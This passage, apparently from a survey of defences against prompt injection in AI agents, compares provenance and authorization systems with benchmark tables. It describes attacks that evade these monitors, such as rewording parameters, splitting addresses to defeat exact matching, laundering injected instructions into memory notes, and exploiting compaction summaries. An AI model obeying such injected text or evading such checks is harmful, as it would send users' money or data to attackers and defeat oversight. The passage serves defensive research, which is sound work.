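The evidence that AGATE blocks actions comes from 12 other scenarios, which involve business tools for tasks such as issuing refunds, deleting mail and sending messages. The team ran them on DeepSeek Harness with three versions of the operator's declaration and counted the denials.

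| Tools the operator allowed | Denied for lack of authorization | Denied by data and path rules |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 5 | 23 |
| Only those each scenario needed | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

In the refund scenario, a file contained a false claim that the user had given standing approval. With no tools allowed in advance, AGATE denied the refund because no real approval existed. If the operator had allowed the refund tool for general use, only the data check could have stopped the call.

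The table counts denied calls, and one attack can produce several if the agent keeps trying, so the counts don't show what share of attacks AGATE stopped. The team also didn't measure how much legitimate work the agent could finish with no tools allowed.

### Rewritten parameters and legitimate reuse

AGATE failed in a mailbox-cleaning scenario where a file contained a forged approval for permanent deletion. AGATE first denied a call because the call's data matched a registered source. After the agent rewrote the parameters, the text no longer matched, and the agent called the simulated deletion tool. An approval tied to exact arguments would not have covered the rewritten call, but a tool the operator has allowed for general use doesn't need such an approval.

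The same matching also blocked legitimate actions. In 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE denied at least one call, with eight denials in all:

- Five blocked legitimate reuse of a file's content.
- Two were false matches on a file's name during read operations.
- One correctly applied the configured data rule.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of these tasks failed as a result. An earlier version also scanned the agent's descriptions of its commands, which often repeated text the agent had just read. Scanning only the fields that carry data removed four more false denials.

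Both kinds of error arise because AGATE infers origin from matching text. A secret may no longer match its source after it is rewritten, and a copied paragraph still matches even if the user wanted it copied. In FIDES and CaMeL, rewording alone doesn't remove a label, but more of the agent's work counts as untrusted as a result.

AGATE has another gap when a call has multiple recipients. A permission granted in advance may cover the call even if only one recipient matches. If the operator has permitted mail to Maria, a message to both Maria and the stranger could pass the authorization check, and the data check would have to stop it.

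### Testing each check on its own

Zhang and colleagues did not test AGATE with one of its two main checks switched off. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, did this for a similar system. Its origin check looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a risky call. Its authorization check compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request. These are the results on a sample of AgentDojo tasks with the model Qwen-3.8-27B:

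| Checks in use | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Origin only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Authorization only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0% | 65.2% |

Used alone, the origin check stopped the attacks but also blocked most of the useful work. On another benchmark, PASB, it let 31% of attacks succeed, while the authorization check let none through. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination showed no security benefit over a simpler version. One reason may be that, in the tested version, the authorization check could restore a call that the origin check had blocked.

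PACE's authorization check already uses some information about origin, so an ordinary permission check may still not be enough. The permissions in PACE come only from the user's authenticated request and can limit a call's arguments. A stranger's address would fail the check because Alice's request doesn't cover it.

### Separating inducement from authorization

AGATE tracks the data a call carries, but it doesn't record which text led the agent to make the call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a system that records this separately from whether the user authorised the call. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to a colleague. A search result contains the file's ID and an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. Both influence what the agent does next, but the ID only fills in a detail of the user's task, while the instruction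 would add a step the user didn't request.

SARA works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted effects, operations and targets.
2. A separate model call reads each tool result without the user's request. If the text urges an action, SARA records the action and its arguments. It makes no judgement about whether the text is malicious.
3. From then on, every call with a real side effect gets a full review. The call must fit the contract and follow from earlier permitted calls, and every argument needs support from the request, the earlier results or a harmless default.
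4. If a tool result first proposed a value as part of an action, the value gains no authority by appearing again in later results. Only the user's request can support it.

This could help when Alice wants to write to the project lead, whose address is in her mail. CaMeL blocks that address, but SARA may accept it if a permitted search returned it as ordinary contact information.

But SARA starts a full review only after it finds text that urges an action, so a false address presented as a plain contact detail might never trigger one. The attacker's wording can also affect whether the model notices that an email is urging something. Unlike a policy engine's blocking, SARA's can therefore depend on phrasing, and its designers say it offers no formal guarantee.

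AGATE was tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with four standard injection wordings. Each cell gives the share of harmless tasks completed, followed by the attack success rate.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 72.5% / 15.79% | 40.9% / 0.11% | 66.7% / 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 65.0% / 16.07% | 25.3% / 0.12% | 56.0% / 0.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 87.7% / 33.28% | 71.7% / 0.28% | 81.2% / 0.62% |
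| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 79.0% / 30.91% | 49.4% / 0.21% | 67.1% / 0.63% |

SARA completed 9 to 31 percentage points more harmless tasks than CaMeL but let slightly more attacks through in three of the four settings. Both models tested are old, and the attackers did not adapt their wording to SARA. SARA's extra model calls and the agent's replanning roughly doubled the number of input tokens.

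SARA's record of urged actions mainly provides security, while its record of earlier permitted calls lets the agent use details that the user couldn't have known in advance. With the record of urged actions switched off, attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.06% to 3.37%, while utility without attacks hardly changed. With the record of permitted calls switched off, no attack succeeded, but utility under attack fell from 63.4% to 53.5%.

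### Four verdicts for Alice's assistant

Suppose Alice's assistant is about to send a summary of her project mail. The delegation is valid if the assistant has permission to send mail for her, and invalid if, for example, that permission has expired. The origin in this table is the source of the recipient's address. The summary may contain outside text in all four cases.

| | Trusted origin: Alice named Maria | Untrusted origin: the stranger's email supplied the address |
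|---|---|---|
| **Valid delegation** | **Allow.** The assistant may send mail, and Alice chose who receives it. | **Block.** The assistant may send mail, but a stranger chose who receives it. |
| **Invalid delegation** | **Block until someone with authority renews the permission.** Alice chose Maria, but her choice doesn't restore an expired permission. | **Block.** The assistant may not send mail, and renewing its permission would not make the stranger's address acceptable. |

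## Agent-Sentry and commercial monitors judge origin with learned models

When an agent is built without labels, a security layer has little to work with beyond the user's request, the tool calls and their results. AGATE infers origin from these by matching text. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) prompts the agent's own model for the origin of each argument and trains a second model to judge the answers. This doesn't require changing the agent's model or its tools.

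Agent-Sentry relies on most company agents having a narrow job. An email assistant often reads a message and then forwards it, but it rarely forwards a message and then deletes it, as an attacker might want it to do to hide the evidence. Past legitimate runs can therefore show what a normal run looks like.

### The agent's model reports its sources

Agent-Sentry adds instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to each tool's description. For every argument, the model must state which earlier step supplied the value and whether it copied the value word for word, derived it or generated it. For the summary Alice wanted, a simplified report could be:

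```json
{
  "tool": "send_email",
  "recipient": {
    "value": "maria@example.com",
    "source": "user request",
    "derivation": "verbatim"
  },
  "body": {
    "value": "The Harbour project is on schedule...",
    "source": "search_mail",
    "derivation": "derived"
  }
}
```

Agent-Sentry removes the extra fields before the tool runs and turns the reports into a graph. In this example, one arrow runs from Alice's request to the email's recipient, and another runs from the mail search to the email's body. In the call the stranger wanted, both arrows start at the mail search.

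Each call that changes something or sends data out then goes through up to three layers:

1. A classifier estimates the probability *p* that the call is malicious. It uses 17 features, such as the call's position in the run, the share of arguments from untrusted tools and the number of sensitive arguments missing from the user's request. It allows the call if *p* < 0.33, blocks it if *p* ≥ 0.66 and otherwise passes it on.
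2. An allowlist holds recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier harmless runs. It allows the call if the values are familiar and come from trusted sources. Otherwise it passes the call on.
3. A language model acts as a judge. It compares the call with the user's request and reads excerpts of the outside text that supplied the arguments. It should allow a value from an ordinary description, such as the account number on a bill, and block one from a passage that gives the agent orders.

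Sequeira and colleagues also built a version of the first layer without a trained classifier. It combines 11 hand-written tests into rules, using labelled harmless and malicious runs to find combinations that occur in only one group. This version allows any call that no rule matches, so an unfamiliar attack could pass without reaching the judge.

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells it to email Lily, a colleague whose address is on the allowlist. The first two layers pass the call to the judge because the address came from an untrusted tool. The judge then blocks the call because the user hadn't asked the agent to email anyone.

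### Results on recorded runs

AgentDojo and AgentDyn have too few tasks to train a classifier, so Sequeira and colleagues had a language model write 757 new tasks for the same seven agents, along with 3,734 rewordings. They kept 3,299 runs in which the agent completed a harmless task and 2,081 in which an injection succeeded, and replayed them through Agent-Sentry. Each cell in the table below gives the share of harmless runs that Agent-Sentry allowed, followed by the share of successful attacks that it missed.

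| Training data | Test data | Trained classifier | Hand-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Other new tasks | 96.4% / 3.2% | 89.3% / 4.7% |
| New tasks | Original benchmark tasks | 64.4% / 9.1% | 79.1% / 5.0% |
| Original tasks | Other original tasks | 69.1% / 8.8% | 87.1% / 6.8% |
| All original tasks | The same original tasks | Not tested | 95.1% / 5.7% |

(In the third row, the classifier also had a tenth of the new data, because the original tasks provided only 126 harmless runs.)

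The paper's abstract reports the figures in the last row, although every run in that test had been used to build the rules. Sequeira and colleagues chose this set-up to compare Agent-Sentry with CaMeL and another system whose policies also cover the whole benchmark. The second and third rows better indicate how Agent-Sentry would handle unfamiliar work.

The drop on the original tasks occurs because they often tell the agent to take an account number from a file, so a legitimate number has the same origin as an injected one. Sequeira and colleagues consider such requests unrealistic, though people do ask assistants to pay a bill stored in a file. Their own tasks more often include the account number or recipient in the request, which makes attacks easier to recognise.

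On the new tasks, these shares of calls stopped at each layer:

| First layer | Decided there | Allowlist | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 96.1% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Hand-written tests | 54.0% | 15.0% | 31.0% |

Even with the trained classifier, 15% of the shopping agent's calls reached the judge. The agent's harmless calls often use product details from outside text.

The judge alone did almost as well, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and missing 4.6% of attacks. Adding the other layers stopped slightly more attacks but also blocked slightly more harmless runs. Their main benefit was cutting the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds. They also make the system less dependent on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the judge alone missed 24.5% of attacks and allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs.

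CaMeL completed 31.0% of the original tasks and let 0.7% of attacks through. The utility comparison favours Agent-Sentry because it only had to allow runs that an agent had already completed, whereas CaMeL had to plan and finish each task itself. Replaying recorded runs also can't show whether an agent would recover after a mistaken block.

### When the model reports a false source

The reports come from the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. A stranger's email could include his address and tell the model to report that Alice supplied it. Even without being told to, the model may attribute an injected value to the user, and the judge's prompt warns of this.

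Agent-Sentry checks the reports against the run by looking for a copied value in both the claimed source and the untrusted text. If it can't identify a source, it treats the source as unknown. The judge's prompt also includes outside text that the agent read but didn't cite. Only seven of the classifier's 17 features depend on the reports, so a false report doesn't automatically produce a wrong verdict.

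The search for a value in untrusted text finds only exact matches, so an email could evade it by giving an address in two halves and having the model report the combined address as derived from Alice's request. The classifier would still register that the full address is missing from her request, but this is also true of many legitimate addresses. Sequeira and colleagues didn't test injections designed to falsify the reports.

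They acknowledge that their checks "reduce rather than eliminate" dependence on the model. They suggest training the agent's model on clear examples of correct reports or running a separate model to track sources. The separate model might still have to read the attacker's text, though it would not be following his orders to act.

Even if every report is correct, an attack could get through because Sequeira and colleagues assume that an injected action always includes at least one value from an untrusted tool. An injection could make Alice's assistant send Maria an extra internal document, using Maria's address from Alice's request and the document's name from a trusted tool. The arguments would have acceptable origins, although a stranger chose the action.

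### PROVISO chooses between two actions

In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use origin to choose between the agent's proposed action and an alternative, which is usually a refusal but can be another way to finish the task. They argue that a monitor that judges an action in isolation ignores what is lost by blocking it.

PROVISO's rule for an acceptable action resembles PACT's. Trusted text, such as the user's request and the company's policy, must authorise the operation and its target, while other arguments may come from outside text. PROVISO learns from labelled examples which action leads to the better outcome, rather than applying this rule directly.

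A standard text encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, *z*. PROVISO transforms the list and adds a learned vector, *e*, for the passage's role *r*, which is trusted text, external text, the proposed action or the alternative:

*m* = *Wz* + *b* + *e*ᵣ

The same sentence therefore has one representation in Alice's request and another in an email. PROVISO searches these representations for relevant passages, compares what it finds and searches again. It then estimates a value *V* for each action *a* and chooses the action with the higher score:

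score(*a*) = *V*(*a*) − *τ*(*a*)

The offset *τ* controls the balance between security and utility. Raising it for refusals makes PROVISO block fewer actions.

In one test case, a user asks the agent to pay the extra cost of a Spotify price increase. The subject line of a bank transaction contains an instruction to change the recipient of a scheduled payment. A competing monitor, TS-Guard, allows the change, but PROVISO blocks it because the user authorised only the extra payment.

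Yan and colleagues tested PROVISO on four kinds of decision. The table compares it with one of the strongest competitors on each.

| Decision | PROVISO | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a malicious add-on for an agent | Caught 124 of 150; rejected 15 of 1,500 harmless ones | SkillGate: caught 95; rejected 19 |
| Refuse a harmful user request | Harm score of 0; completed 80 of 80 harmless tasks | AGrail: harm score of 2.65; completed 35 |
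| Block an unsafe tool call | Missed 1 of 340; blocked 5 of 367 harmless calls | TS-Guard: missed 33; blocked 20 |
| Resist injections on AgentDojo | Attack success 0.28%; utility 87.6%, or 85.4% under attack | SecAlign: attack success 3.46%; utility 88.7%, or 83.4% under attack |

Yan and colleagues gave PROVISO an advantage by training it separately on examples from each benchmark while using the released versions of its competitors. They didn't test attacks adapted to PROVISO.

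The results provide little evidence about the value of origin. On the add-on task, removing the role vectors lowered F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, only from 85.8 to 85.3, which is within the margin of error. The "trusted" text in that task was the add-on's description of its own purpose, which an attacker would write. For tool calls, PROVISO received summaries that a language model had written after reading everything, including tool results, so an injection could influence even the summary in the trusted role.

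On AgentDojo, PROVISO chose between two complete runs, each already protected by another defence. The slot for external text held only a fixed description, and the tool results appeared inside the two runs. PROVISO safely completed 2,147 of 2,516 attacked tasks, compared with 2,066 if it had always chosen the usual run and 2,034 if it had always chosen the alternative. This gain came from choosing well between the runs, but it requires running every task twice in a copy of the environment that the company can reset.

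A payment test gives better evidence that comparing sources helps. The user authorised an invoice, and outside notes contradicted it in a quarter of the cases. Removing the second search cut utility from 88.5% to 78.5%, and the loss was about 13 percentage points greater when the sources conflicted. The test didn't remove the role vectors, so it doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from labelling the sources.

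### Provenance-Aware Transformers reduce attention to untrusted text

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) builds origin into the language model itself. Its Provenance-Aware Transformers modify the transformer architecture behind most language models. The application gives every token a "ring" number: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other trusted text, and 3 for untrusted text.

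When a transformer processes a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much it uses each earlier token. Ordinary attention has no separate input for a token's source. The new model adds a term, *B*, that depends on the two tokens' rings:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) / √*d* + *B*(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*)

Here *qᵢ* and *kⱼ* are vectors computed from the tokens, and *d* is their length. *B* starts at −*δ*, a large negative number, when a token from the user or the model attends to untrusted text, and at zero for all other pairs. Training then adjusts *B*. Subtracting *δ* multiplies the untrusted token's weight by *e*^(−*δ*) before the model rescales the weights to add up to one. If *δ* were 10, the multiplier would be about 1/22,000.

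The model also adds a learned vector for the ring to each token. Training has two stages, with 105,000 general examples to preserve ordinary abilities and then 60,200 examples with and without injections. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on four sets of injections:

| Version | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
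| Training on injections, no rings | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Training with rings | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| Training with rings, *B* switched off | 72.0% | 77.8% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

Training on injections alone accounts for much of the improvement, but the rings help on the three sets that differ from the training data. Without *B*, the model becomes more vulnerable than the original, so the ring vectors alone don't protect it.

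The rings also worked against attackers who could use the model's weights to search for effective wording but couldn't change the ring their words were in. One such attack, GCG, succeeded in 50.7% of cases against the original model and 1.4% against the new one. The success rate of another, NeuExe, fell from 48.4% to 1.6% according to the paper's table, but from 47.8% to 0.9% according to its text.

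Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model suppresses everything in ring 3, including useful information. If Alice's application put all outside mail there, her assistant could hardly summarise it. In the injection training data, the labels already separated the attack from the useful text, since only the injected words were in ring 3 and the surrounding document was in ring 2. A mail system could not label an email this way, because it can identify the email as coming from outside but not which sentence is an injection.

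Zhang and colleagues measured utility by having a language model compare the new models' answers to general instructions with the originals'. After adjusting for length, it rated the new version's answers better in 48.8% of comparisons for Llama and 42.7% for Mistral-7B, where 50% means equal quality. This test doesn't measure how well the models use outside documents, and the injection tests involved tasks such as classifying text and solving maths problems, not running tools.

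They suggest using more rings, for example to separate trusted documents from untrusted ones. This would help with a company's own files, but Alice's assistant would still need a way to use a stranger's email without obeying it.

### Proofpoint's claims about intent

Companies also sell monitors for agents that other companies built. Help Net Security's *Proofpoint addresses AI threats with intent-based security* describes Proofpoint AI Security, which the security company Proofpoint announced in March 2026. Proofpoint says the product observes prompts, responses and data flows on employees' computers, in browser extensions and on MCP connections. It says its detection models assess whether an action fits the original request, the customer's policies and the agent's purpose, and flag risky actions before they do damage.

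Help Net Security reports no attack success rate or utility figure and cites no independent test, so the announcement is evidence only of what Proofpoint says it sells and doesn't show how well the product works.

Judging whether an action fits the user's intent differs from enforcing a rule on origin, and the two can disagree:

| Situation | Does the action seem to fit the request? | Does its origin satisfy the rule? |
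|---|---|---|
| Alice asks her assistant to write to the project lead, and a stranger's email gives a false address for him | Yes | No |
| An agent hired to process invoices renews a subscription, using details from trusted company records | No | Yes |

An intent monitor could miss the false address because Alice asked the agent to write to the project lead. An origin rule would block it but allow the subscription renewal, which an intent monitor might catch. Proofpoint also offers access controls and policy enforcement, so its product may contain fixed rules, but it's unclear from the announcement whether any depend on the source of an argument.

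### Which verdicts can change with the wording

Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry with three standard injection wordings. It blocked 91.5% of 532 successful attacks with the first, 92.3% of 78 with the second and 90.8% of 65 with the third. They conclude that detection depends on the structure of the run, not on the wording.

That conclusion is too strong, because nobody had adapted the wordings to Agent-Sentry. PIGuard also stopped every fixed attack on Gemini before Nasr and colleagues' search found wordings that got past it. The table shows what could happen if an attacker reworded an injection but the agent still proposed the same call.

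| System | Could rewording change the outcome? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry's classifier and allowlist | Yes, indirectly | The model may report another source, or an exact match may fail |
| Agent-Sentry's judge | Yes | It reads excerpts of the outside text |
| PROVISO | Yes | Its encoder reads the outside text |
| Proofpoint's intent detection, as the company describes it | Yes | It analyses the content of prompts and responses |
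| FIDES's label check | No | The labels depend on where the data came from |

Provenance-Aware Transformers don't fit in the table because they influence the model's output and don't decide whether to allow a call. Rewording can't change a token's ring, but it can still change the model's output, as the few successful GCG attacks show.

A company can combine a learned monitor with a fixed check by letting the monitor block calls but not allow any that the fixed check has blocked. An attacker who found wording that got past the monitor still couldn't get a call past the fixed check if it had blocked that call.

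## Memory, summaries and relays can erase the record of origin

A fixed check can use a call's origin only if the record of that origin still exists when the agent proposes the call. Most of the designs so far keep the record for a single run. But agents also save notes for later runs, summarise long conversations and pass text to other agents. At each of these steps, a model may rewrite the text, and the software may not copy the record of origin to the new version.

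### Notes that lose their source

Many agents have a long-term memory. A model condenses what the agent saw into short notes, and the agent retrieves the relevant ones in later tasks. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some of that material came from an outsider. The note may keep the detail the attacker wants the agent to act on, but present it as the user's own history, habit or approval.

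Suppose a stranger emails Alice about how to handle a certain kind of payment, and her agent saves the procedure as one she follows. Weeks later, she asks the agent for help with such a payment. It hasn't read the stranger's email in this run, so a context label that resets with each run would mark the context as trusted.

The researchers' tests each had two tasks. In the first, the agent read outside content and a model wrote notes on it. In the second, the agent retrieved the notes and had a chance to take a consequential action that the user hadn't authorised. The harmless cases involved similar actions, but with a recorded confirmation from the user.

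Six models wrote the notes. Their prompt asked for helpful notes and didn't tell them to track sources. "Origin lost" in this table means the note presented outside content as user history, an established workflow or an approval.

| Model that wrote the notes | Origin lost, invented cases | Attack success, invented cases | Origin lost, AgentDojo-based cases | Attack success, AgentDojo-based cases |
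|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7% | 26.7% | 95.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 49.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 5.2% |

The notes nearly always lost the record of their origin, while attack success varied widely. A note can still cause harm after a failed attack, because it stays in memory and another task may retrieve it.

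These models are small and old. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory software. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but it came from the user in one and from a tool, a third party or the assistant in the other.

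In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least one claim gained authority that its source didn't have. In the other combination, the model saved none of the claims that the user hadn't made. On average, 17.8% of the claims that the user hadn't made gained authority, ranging from 5.2% with GPT-5.5 to 30.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are low partly because the models saved only 26% of the claims, and about two thirds of those gained authority. When Zhan and colleagues gave agents notes that had lost their source, the agents took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time.

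### Source notes and gates on their own

One possible fix is to have the model write the source into each note. Another is to add a gate that requires a recorded confirmation before consequential actions. Xu and colleagues tested both, separately and together, with notes written by Qwen2.5-3B. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then, where reported, the share of harmless actions blocked.

| Version | Invented cases | AgentDojo-based cases |
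|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 86.7% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary notes, with a filter that looks for signs of an outside source | 86.7% | 8.3% |
| Notes that state their source | 96.7% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary notes and a gate | 0% / 100% | 0% / 8.3% |
| Notes that state their source, with the filter | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Protected source records and a gate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The filter didn't help with ordinary notes because the signs it looked for were already gone. Stating the source didn't help either, since the agent could read that a note came from outside and still act on it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that an agent granted access equally often whether a confident claim in its memory cited no source, a user or a forged official source.

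The gate alone stopped every attack, but in the invented cases it also stopped every harmless action. The user had confirmed those actions, but the ordinary notes did not reliably record the confirmation.

The fifth row weakens the argument for a gate, because filtering notes that stated their source worked just as well in these tests. But that filter relies on model-written text, which an attacker can try to influence. In separate tests with forged confirmations, text-based guards that accepted the forgeries let attacks through.

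Asking a model to work out the source afterwards also failed. In tests based on recorded AgentDojo runs, a strict version of this check blocked every harmless action, and a permissive one let 98.4% of attacks through.

### A firewall for memory

The last row of the table is the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF). The model writes only the note's text. The platform fills in separate fields for the source, trust level, history of changes and risk, and the model can't edit them. There are six trust levels:

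unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

A note may combine several sources, so PPMF assigns trust to each claim in it, such as an account number or a web address. A claim can't have more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(sources of the claim)

The only exception is a recorded endorsement for the same user, target, kind of action and scope. A tool can't raise trust either. If a trusted tool reads a stranger's web page, the tool's output gets the page's trust level.

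Before a tool runs, ordinary code finds the notes behind the call. It uses a direct reference to a note if there is one. Otherwise, it compares the call's arguments with accounts, addresses and file names in the protected fields. If the match is unclear, it keeps all the candidates and uses the lowest trust level among them. The action then determines how much trust the call needs:

- **Reading or searching:** external content is enough.
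- **Opening a saved workflow or account page:** the support must come from the user's history or higher.
- **Sending, deleting, buying or changing a password:** the user must have confirmed it.

No attack got past PPMF in the main tests, including 629 based on recorded AgentDojo runs. It also allowed every confirmed action when the records were complete and the agent retrieved the right notes. The next table shows the results for the recorded runs when something was missing or false.

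| Condition | Attack success rate | Harmless actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of source records missing | 0% | 88.7% |
| 20% of source records missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |
| 20 irrelevant notes added, 10 notes retrieved | 0% | 79.4% |
| 20 irrelevant notes added, 20 notes retrieved | 0% | 99.0% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of actions given too low a risk | 11.2% | 100% |

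Missing information reduces utility, while false information lets attacks through. PPMF therefore depends on the platform recording confirmations and risks correctly.

These results give little evidence of how much PPMF would disrupt ordinary work, because the harmless actions already had confirmations. Even if Alice has sent Maria a summary every Friday for a year, a note from that history can't authorise the next email. In 50 test cases without enough support, PPMF blocked the first attempt and allowed the action after one confirmation. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how people would respond to confirmation requests over months of use.

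In the main comparison's AgentDojo-based cases with Qwen2.5-14B, all 24 harmless actions ran with PPMF, but only one ran when there was no defence. A gate can only stop actions, so the improvement must come from something else, probably the different notes. The researchers also didn't run FIDES or CaMeL for comparison.

Zhan and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. A model picked the message that best supported each note, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label, which the software stored with the note. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0%. The share of legitimate tasks completed hardly changed, at 39.7% without the labels and 40.0% with them. Both figures were low, partly because notes that a task needed were never saved or retrieved.

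### Summaries that take the user's place

An agent can also lose the record of origin within one conversation. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the application has a model summarise the earlier part, a process called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time, the application inserted the summary as a user message.

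This matters for a security layer that gets its permissions from the user's request. The researchers tested one called Progent, in which a language model reads the latest user message and writes a policy listing the permitted tool calls. After compaction, that message mixes the user's words with text from tools and documents, so anything an outsider wrote can appear to be part of the request.

Whether the policy changed depended on the role attached to the summary. In one test, the summary had the user role, and the new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs. When the application presented the same summaries as tool results, the policy didn't change in any of 28 runs.

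Progent's published integrations write one policy for the whole conversation, so a later summary can't alter it. Fei and colleagues changed Progent to write a new policy for each request, because agents completed only 7 of 60 second tasks with the original policy and 41 of 60 with a new one. The vulnerability they measured therefore comes partly from this change.

In their clearest test, a user gives the agent her landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account number as an ordinary fact. The application then compacts the conversation, and the user asks the agent to pay the rent.

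When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 189 of 320. Neither model allowed the payment when it wrote the policy from the user's own messages. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs under the policy written from the summary.

A summary can also drop a limit without naming the attacker. Among 410 banking policies based on summaries that left out the attacker's account, 78 still allowed the transfer, usually because they didn't restrict the recipient. Agents running under policies with gaps like this completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 runs, finding the missing account or address by rereading the attacker's text.

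### Why a better summary isn't enough

Newer models are good at spotting injected instructions. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attack in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. But in the rent test, where the attacker wrote a plain account number, they flagged only 30 of 319.

Fei and colleagues prove that this problem has no solution in the text alone. Let *p*_L be the probability that a policy allows payment to the account in a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker wrote the record. For any system that sees only the text:

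*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

*P*_L and *P*_A describe how likely each possible text is in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The system's chance of allowing the payment depends only on the text and lies between 0 and 1, so its average can't differ between the two cases by more than TV. If the forged notice looks exactly like a real one, the system must allow the payment equally often in both cases.

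### Keeping the user's own words

The proposed remedy gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs:

1. When the user sends a message, software outside the agent adds a code computed with a secret key, so that any later change to the message will show.
2. At compaction, the software copies all these messages word for word, in order, and adds a code for the whole list. The agent still gets the summary.
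3. Before Progent writes the next policy, a gate checks the codes, the order and the number of messages. It passes on only the user's messages. If a check fails, the new policy allows no tool calls.

The number matters because an attacker could gain from removing a message, such as one in which Alice cancels a payment.

Fei and colleagues ran 40 attacked AgentDojo tasks with several combinations of inputs:

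| Policy based on | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest request only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
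| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The only attack that succeeded with the gate also succeeded without compaction. Moving the summary out of the user's place worked almost as well as the gate in this test. But in the rent test, a policy based only on the latest request always left the recipient unrestricted, because the user had given the account number earlier. With the gate, the policy blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

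OpenAI made a simpler change in October 2026. The reviewer that approves actions in Codex now treats a summary as the assistant's words instead of the user's. When the researchers altered a summary to include a false payment request, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 calls and the new one approved none. The researchers also built their own filter on the same principle. It matched the gate as long as the messages stayed inside one program, but it accepted copied records from a file that the agent could edit, while the gate rejected them.

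The gate protects only what the user said. Like the earlier designs, it does not solve the problem of forged notices that she asks the agent to follow or outside text that she pastes into a message.

### Text passed between agents

The same confusion arises when one agent gives work to another. In Claude Code, a parent agent writes the prompt that starts a sub-agent, and the application delivers that prompt as a user message. In tests of CaMeL with teams of agents, an injection got through in the same way.

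*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) examines relays in systems that use MCP. In its example, an attacker hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature. A tool extracts the instruction as text, and the agent that called the tool passes it to a coordinating agent, which treats it as the first agent's output. A scanner that checks only the email's text misses the instruction because it is still in the image at that point.

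The remedy is to have the MCP layer, the software that handles all tool calls, keep the record of origin. When a decoding tool returns text, the layer labels it untrusted and signs the label, the text and the list of inputs with a secret key. It keeps this record in its own ledger and gives the agent only a reference number. It also lists which agents' contexts the text has entered and updates that list when one agent messages another.

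Before a consequential action, the layer looks up everything the call depends on. It blocks the call if a signature is wrong, an input is missing from the ledger, or untrusted text has influenced the arguments or entered the context.

Yocam and colleagues tested 24 attacks that used hidden text with various disguises. All 24 succeeded without a defence, and 15 got past each of two text scanners. The MCP layer stopped all 24, and so did a basic tracker without signatures. The signatures and the ledger made a difference only when an agent in the chain was dishonest, as this table shows.

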